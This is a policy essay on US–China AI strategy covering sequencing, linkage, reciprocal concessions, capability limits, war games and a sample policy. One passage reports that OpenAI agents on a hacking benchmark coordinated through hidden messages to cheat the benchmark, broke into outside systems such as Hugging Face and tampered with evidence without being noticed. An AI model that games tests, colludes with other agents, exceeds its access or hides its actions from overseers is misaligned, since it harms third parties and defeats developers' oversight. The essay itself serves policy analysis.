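A government can secure a lead and then negotiate, negotiate first, or do both at once. Each order rests on different assumptions.

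| Order | Leverage | Time | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first | A rival that is losing will accept terms. | The lead will arrive before the danger does. | The rival believes the leader will settle instead of pressing on. |
| Talks first | Both sides already have enough to offer. | A deal is quicker to get than a lead. | Each side will keep a bargain that the other cannot yet check. |
| Both at once | Pressure gives the rival a reason to talk. | Neither can wait for the other. | The rival can tell pressure from an attempt to defeat it. |

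In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued for an American lead in AI. It expected a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and argued that safety talks go best when that lead is large.

Winston Churchill said much the same about the atomic bomb in October 1948, when he urged the West to settle with Moscow while only the West had the weapon. Washington had already offered terms in the Baruch Plan of June 1946, under which an international authority would first take control of atomic energy and the United States would then give up its bombs. Stalin refused a deal that would have left only the Americans knowing how to build a bomb. The four-year American monopoly ended without an agreement when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

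A lead can also make the leader less interested in a deal, as Goldstein and Salib illustrate with a runner who has a long head start. Anyone who uses the leverage argument should therefore say how large a lead is enough to start talks and what Washington would then offer. Anthropic's paper suggests a lead of 12 to 24 months but doesn't specify what Washington would offer.

Talks can also come too early. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without inspections or a signed agreement. Moscow prepared in secret, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and in October exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but atmospheric tests only in April 1962. An AI developer that let its research teams break up during a pause could lose time in the same way.

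NATO tried both approaches at once in December 1979. It announced that it would station 572 new missiles in Europe from 1983 and offered talks to limit them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived, returned to negotiations in 1985, and signed the missile treaty in 1987, eight years after the announcement. Supporters credit the missiles, while critics credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who might have signed without them.

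AI policy probably doesn't have eight years. Anthropic hoped for its lead by 2028, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If both dates are right, talks that wait for the lead will start after the danger has arrived. Pursuing the lead and holding talks at the same time is the safer default, mainly because preparing inspections is slow and has to start early whoever is ahead.

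### Whether to link chip controls to safety talks

Linkage makes progress on one issue depend on progress on another. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger held back talks on long-range missiles for much of 1969, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to compromise. Moscow did little, and the talks began that November anyway. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's main harbour two weeks before a summit in Moscow. The Soviet leaders still received him and signed the first missile limits, because they wanted the limits for their own sake.

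Linkage did more harm when Congress made it public. A law signed in January 1975 tied normal trade terms to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within days, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

Gorbachev gave up a linkage of his own. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he agreed to remove medium-range missiles only if the United States also limited its missile defence programme, and the meeting ended without an agreement. He dropped the condition in February 1987, and the two countries signed the missile treaty that December.

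*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) favours linkage by threat. It argues that China will not accept an AI pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The paper is probably right that China would refuse permanent second place. But the threat would invite Beijing to restrict minerals again, which worked for it in 2025, and public ultimatums have a discouraging record.

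Offering chips as a reward has a different problem, because the buyer keeps them if the deal collapses. In his interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried less about Chinese companies renting computing power from American firms than about chip sales, because the owner can cut off rented chips instantly. He still wanted Washington to stop large-scale renting before long. But the ability to cut off access makes rented compute a better reward than chips. Washington could license it for a few months at a time to companies that admit inspectors, although the companies would keep any models they trained in the meantime.

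A sensible rule is to keep the incident channel unconditional, since both countries need it most when relations are bad, and to consider tying an agreement to other issues only when it sets a verified limit. Both sides would give up enough under such a limit that each may want something in return.

### Osgood's small announced concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start reducing tension without first trusting each other or striking a bargain. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

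1. Announce a small concession in advance and explain that it belongs to a plan for reducing tension.
2. Choose something the rival can check and that does not weaken the ability to retaliate.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Carry out the concession on schedule, whatever the rival says.
5. Make the next step larger if the rival responds. If it doesn't, try a few more small ones before stopping, and answer any attempt to exploit them.

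Because the first steps are unconditional, the two governments do not have to negotiate over who moves first. The rival also has time to decide whether the policy is a trick.

President John F. Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the Soviet government stopped jamming American broadcasts, and Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The partial test ban followed in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment", but there was no comparison case to show whether Osgood's method led to the agreement. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and they might have reached the same agreement anyway.

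The method can also fail. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests before he ended it in February 1987. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, so reassurance would not have produced a matching halt. By September 1991, however, both sides wanted to get rid of their short-range nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced that month that he would withdraw most of the American ones from abroad, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

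An American government could apply the method by publishing a technique for containing AI agents or the results of its tests on a Chinese model. It should not begin by pausing its largest training runs, because Beijing could not verify the pause and the United States would give up too much if nobody followed.

### How Amodei changed his position

Amodei has supported several of these combinations within two years, although he has wanted strict chip controls throughout. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed seeking a lead first and offering terms afterwards. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would use its control of the chip supply to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to join than to compete.

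Early in 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. He was sceptical about cooperating with Beijing unless someone produced compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he said people who wanted a pause should make developing that evidence their "number one task". According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on. The same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quoted him comparing the sale of H200 chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

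Amodei made his next proposal in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and "less naturally aligned" countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. He also wanted governments to test AI models much as they test aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary fairly soon, but that it was too early to design them.

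Three months later he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident at OpenAI that began with a test of hacking skills.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) dates the incident to 8–20 July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, some of them on a benchmark called ExploitGym that included tasks with no legitimate solution. Since May, agents had been leaving messages for each other in a store of software packages. In July, 1,196 agents found these messages, and more than 700 used the store to discuss cheating. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark. Agents then broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, and tampered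 with the evidence. OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice, although the agents wrote in near-English on its own computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm could do if its goals differed as much from those of its developers. He saw the incident as close to the evidence he had asked for in 2025. It is strong evidence that agents can coordinate against their instructions without a leading company noticing, but it gives less support to his forecast of six to 12 months, which also depends on how quickly capabilities and defences improve.

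His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- Each company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this needs government help, because competition law can forbid it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

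The first step resembles one of Osgood's, because Anthropic announced it in advance and did not wait for its rivals. The White House accord of 29 September recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarised the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed three export-control bills at the same time and argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

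### Objections from both directions

Supporters of containment object that pacing uses up the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's answer, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But he also wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and the United States is only about six to nine months ahead, so pacing within the present lead can't provide that much time. He needs either tighter controls to widen the lead or China's agreement to slow down as well, which explains why he asks for both.

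Beijing objected to the combination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

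Some American critics agree with part of this. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what counts as a lead, since one country can have the best model and the other the most robots. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act.

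Critics more worried about the technology think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best safety practices are woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The embedded evaluators partly address his concern, but only a law could keep them there if a company changed its mind.

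The Chinese objection is the most serious for policy. Wanting both controls and cooperation is consistent, as NATO showed, but NATO told Moscow what it could do to stop the missile deployment. Amodei's plan calls for China to slow down and accept inspections while the chip controls stay in place. In return, China would get a lower risk of disaster, which is a real benefit only if its leaders believe the risk is high and that the American companies would slow down too.

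### Agreed limits on capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that companies could use to pace themselves. OpenAI built on the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

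Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss. Each company would promise not to go below a given perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

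Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could also game it easily. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

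An alternative is to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does. This would hinder safety research, but it may suit rivals best, since a Chinese inspector could count an American company's chips more easily than judge the purpose of each experiment.

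Neither Pachocki's proposal nor Kaplan's reply would bind China, because both are about what developers choose to do. To extend the idea to China, the two governments would have to choose between a ceiling and a speed limit. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. With a ceiling at the present American level, China would catch up in about seven months. If both countries halved their speed instead, China would need 14 months to reach today's American level, and the United States would still be ahead then. Beijing should therefore prefer the ceiling, and Washington the speed limit. Goldstein and Salib's point about second place suggests that only the ceiling, or a speed limit looser for the country behind, has much chance of success.

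China would give up almost nothing under a ceiling until its companies reached it, so its signature would be weak evidence of Beijing's aims. Once they reached it, Chinese developers would have to let someone test their unreleased models on text the models had never seen, and account for their reinforcement learning. Released models would be easier to check, because anyone can measure the loss when a Chinese company publishes the weights from before reinforcement learning, which is impossible for the closed American models.

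This work can start before anyone agrees on a limit. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the government's dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let both countries pace development without naively trusting each other.

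### What war games can test

In a war game, people play governments and companies and respond to each other in a crisis or under a new policy. This is a good way to find steps that the planners forgot. It can't show how likely an outcome is, because the players know it is a game and the designers decide what technology can do.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, has the longest record. Teams play governments and technology companies, choose policies and research projects, and respond to one another over several turns, while facilitators decide the results. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In these games, races were destabilising, and good outcomes usually depended on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but had trouble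 making them last, and cyberattacks and theft mattered a great deal. These are the facilitators' observations of a game they helped to run, so they help identify problems to plan for but are weak evidence that cooperation works.

RAND has studied narrower questions. In a game reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players representing the United States, China and other Asian countries managed a crisis in which autonomous weapons were widespread. The speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended. In Robot Insurgency, a more recent RAND exercise, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to cyberattacks. They could not settle on a strategy until they knew whether a state, a terrorist group or an AI system was responsible, and they lacked good tools for finding out.

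An adviser testing a combined policy should play it out as a game several times with different people, secretly changing China's aims between games. The Chinese team should seek security in some games and dominance in others. If the American players respond the same way each time, the policy gives them no way to tell which aim China has. The players should include people who know Chinese politics well, and the adviser should write down the expected result beforehand.

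Few organisations can run many games, so success is easy to overrate. Even if a policy passes six games, its true failure rate could be almost 40 percent, because a policy that fails 39 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all six.

Officials may also ignore a war game that goes badly. In the Sigma games of 1964, American officials and officers found that bombing North Vietnam did not make it give in, but the United States still began sustained bombing in March 1965.

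### Team B, a test that confirmed its own assumptions

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet power. Critics had accused the CIA of complacency, with some reason, since it had underestimated Soviet missile deployment in the 1960s. The best-known group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims and came to be called Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had drafted NSC 68. The organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of Moscow than the CIA did.

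Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Its treatment of evidence was sometimes alarming. When it found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the absence might mean Moscow had already deployed one. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

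Outside review was a good idea, but Team B argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat, and no other team argued the opposite. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces, so Team B had been pushing the estimates in the wrong direction.

A better exercise on China would use two outside teams, one that suspects the official estimate is too mild and one that thinks it is too harsh. Each team would say in advance what evidence would change its mind, and a third group would compare the results. An analyst who sees no Chinese superintelligence project and infers that China is hiding one well should have to say what they would expect to see if there were no project.

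### A sample policy

The following draft is for an American government in December 2026. It assumes that superintelligence might be close, China's aims are uncertain, and a hostile China should gain little from any single step. The numbers are judgements that officials should debate before adopting.

| What Washington does | Condition | Review date | Sign that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
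| Keeps its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and does not trade them for promises | None | 1 March 2027 | American factories go three months without rare earths. Washington then suspends its newest control. |
| Staffs the incident channel day and night, publishes its triggers and tests it weekly | Beijing names an official who may answer | 1 April 2027 | Beijing leaves the tests unanswered for two months. The line stays open, but the last two steps stop. |
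| Publishes its methods and results from testing Kimi K3 for dangerous abilities, leaving out details that would help an attacker | None, and Beijing may choose its own response | 1 July 2027 | Beijing does nothing after this step and two more like it. |
| Licenses up to 5,000 rented H100s, for six months at a time, to Chinese companies that admit inspectors, and opens one American data centre to Chinese inspectors | The incident channel works | 1 October 2027 | Inspectors lose access or find a hidden training run. Washington cuts off the chips the same day. |
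| Negotiates a ceiling on capability that binds both countries | Inspectors have checked a real training run in each country | 31 December 2027 | Either country cannot account for its largest clusters. |

The policy should lapse on 31 December 2027 unless officials renew it, so that it doesn't continue out of habit. The first review comes after the 17 February licence deadline for remote access, when Beijing's response to that rule should be clearer.

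Officials should revisit the plan early in two cases. If they find that the Chinese state is gathering the best chips for a secret frontier project, they should suspend the last two steps and keep the incident channel. If AI agents cause serious damage outside a laboratory, or AI takes over most AI research faster than people can oversee it, officials should start negotiating the ceiling at once. They could monitor AI's role in research with the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Outside evaluators would have to check the results, and China would need to produce comparable figures.

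The offer of rented chips is the most controversial part. Five thousand H100s are about half a percent of the capacity that Chinese firms were expected to rent abroad by the end of 2026, but more than twice as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. That might be enough to interest a start-up such as Moonshot without doing much for China as a whole. Supporters of containment would object that a company could train a useful model in six months and keep it. Beijing might object that Washington was offering back a small part of what it had just taken away, and forbid Chinese companies to apply, as it discouraged them from buying the H20. Washington would then have learned something about what Beijing wants in return for an inspection, and given up only one set of test results.
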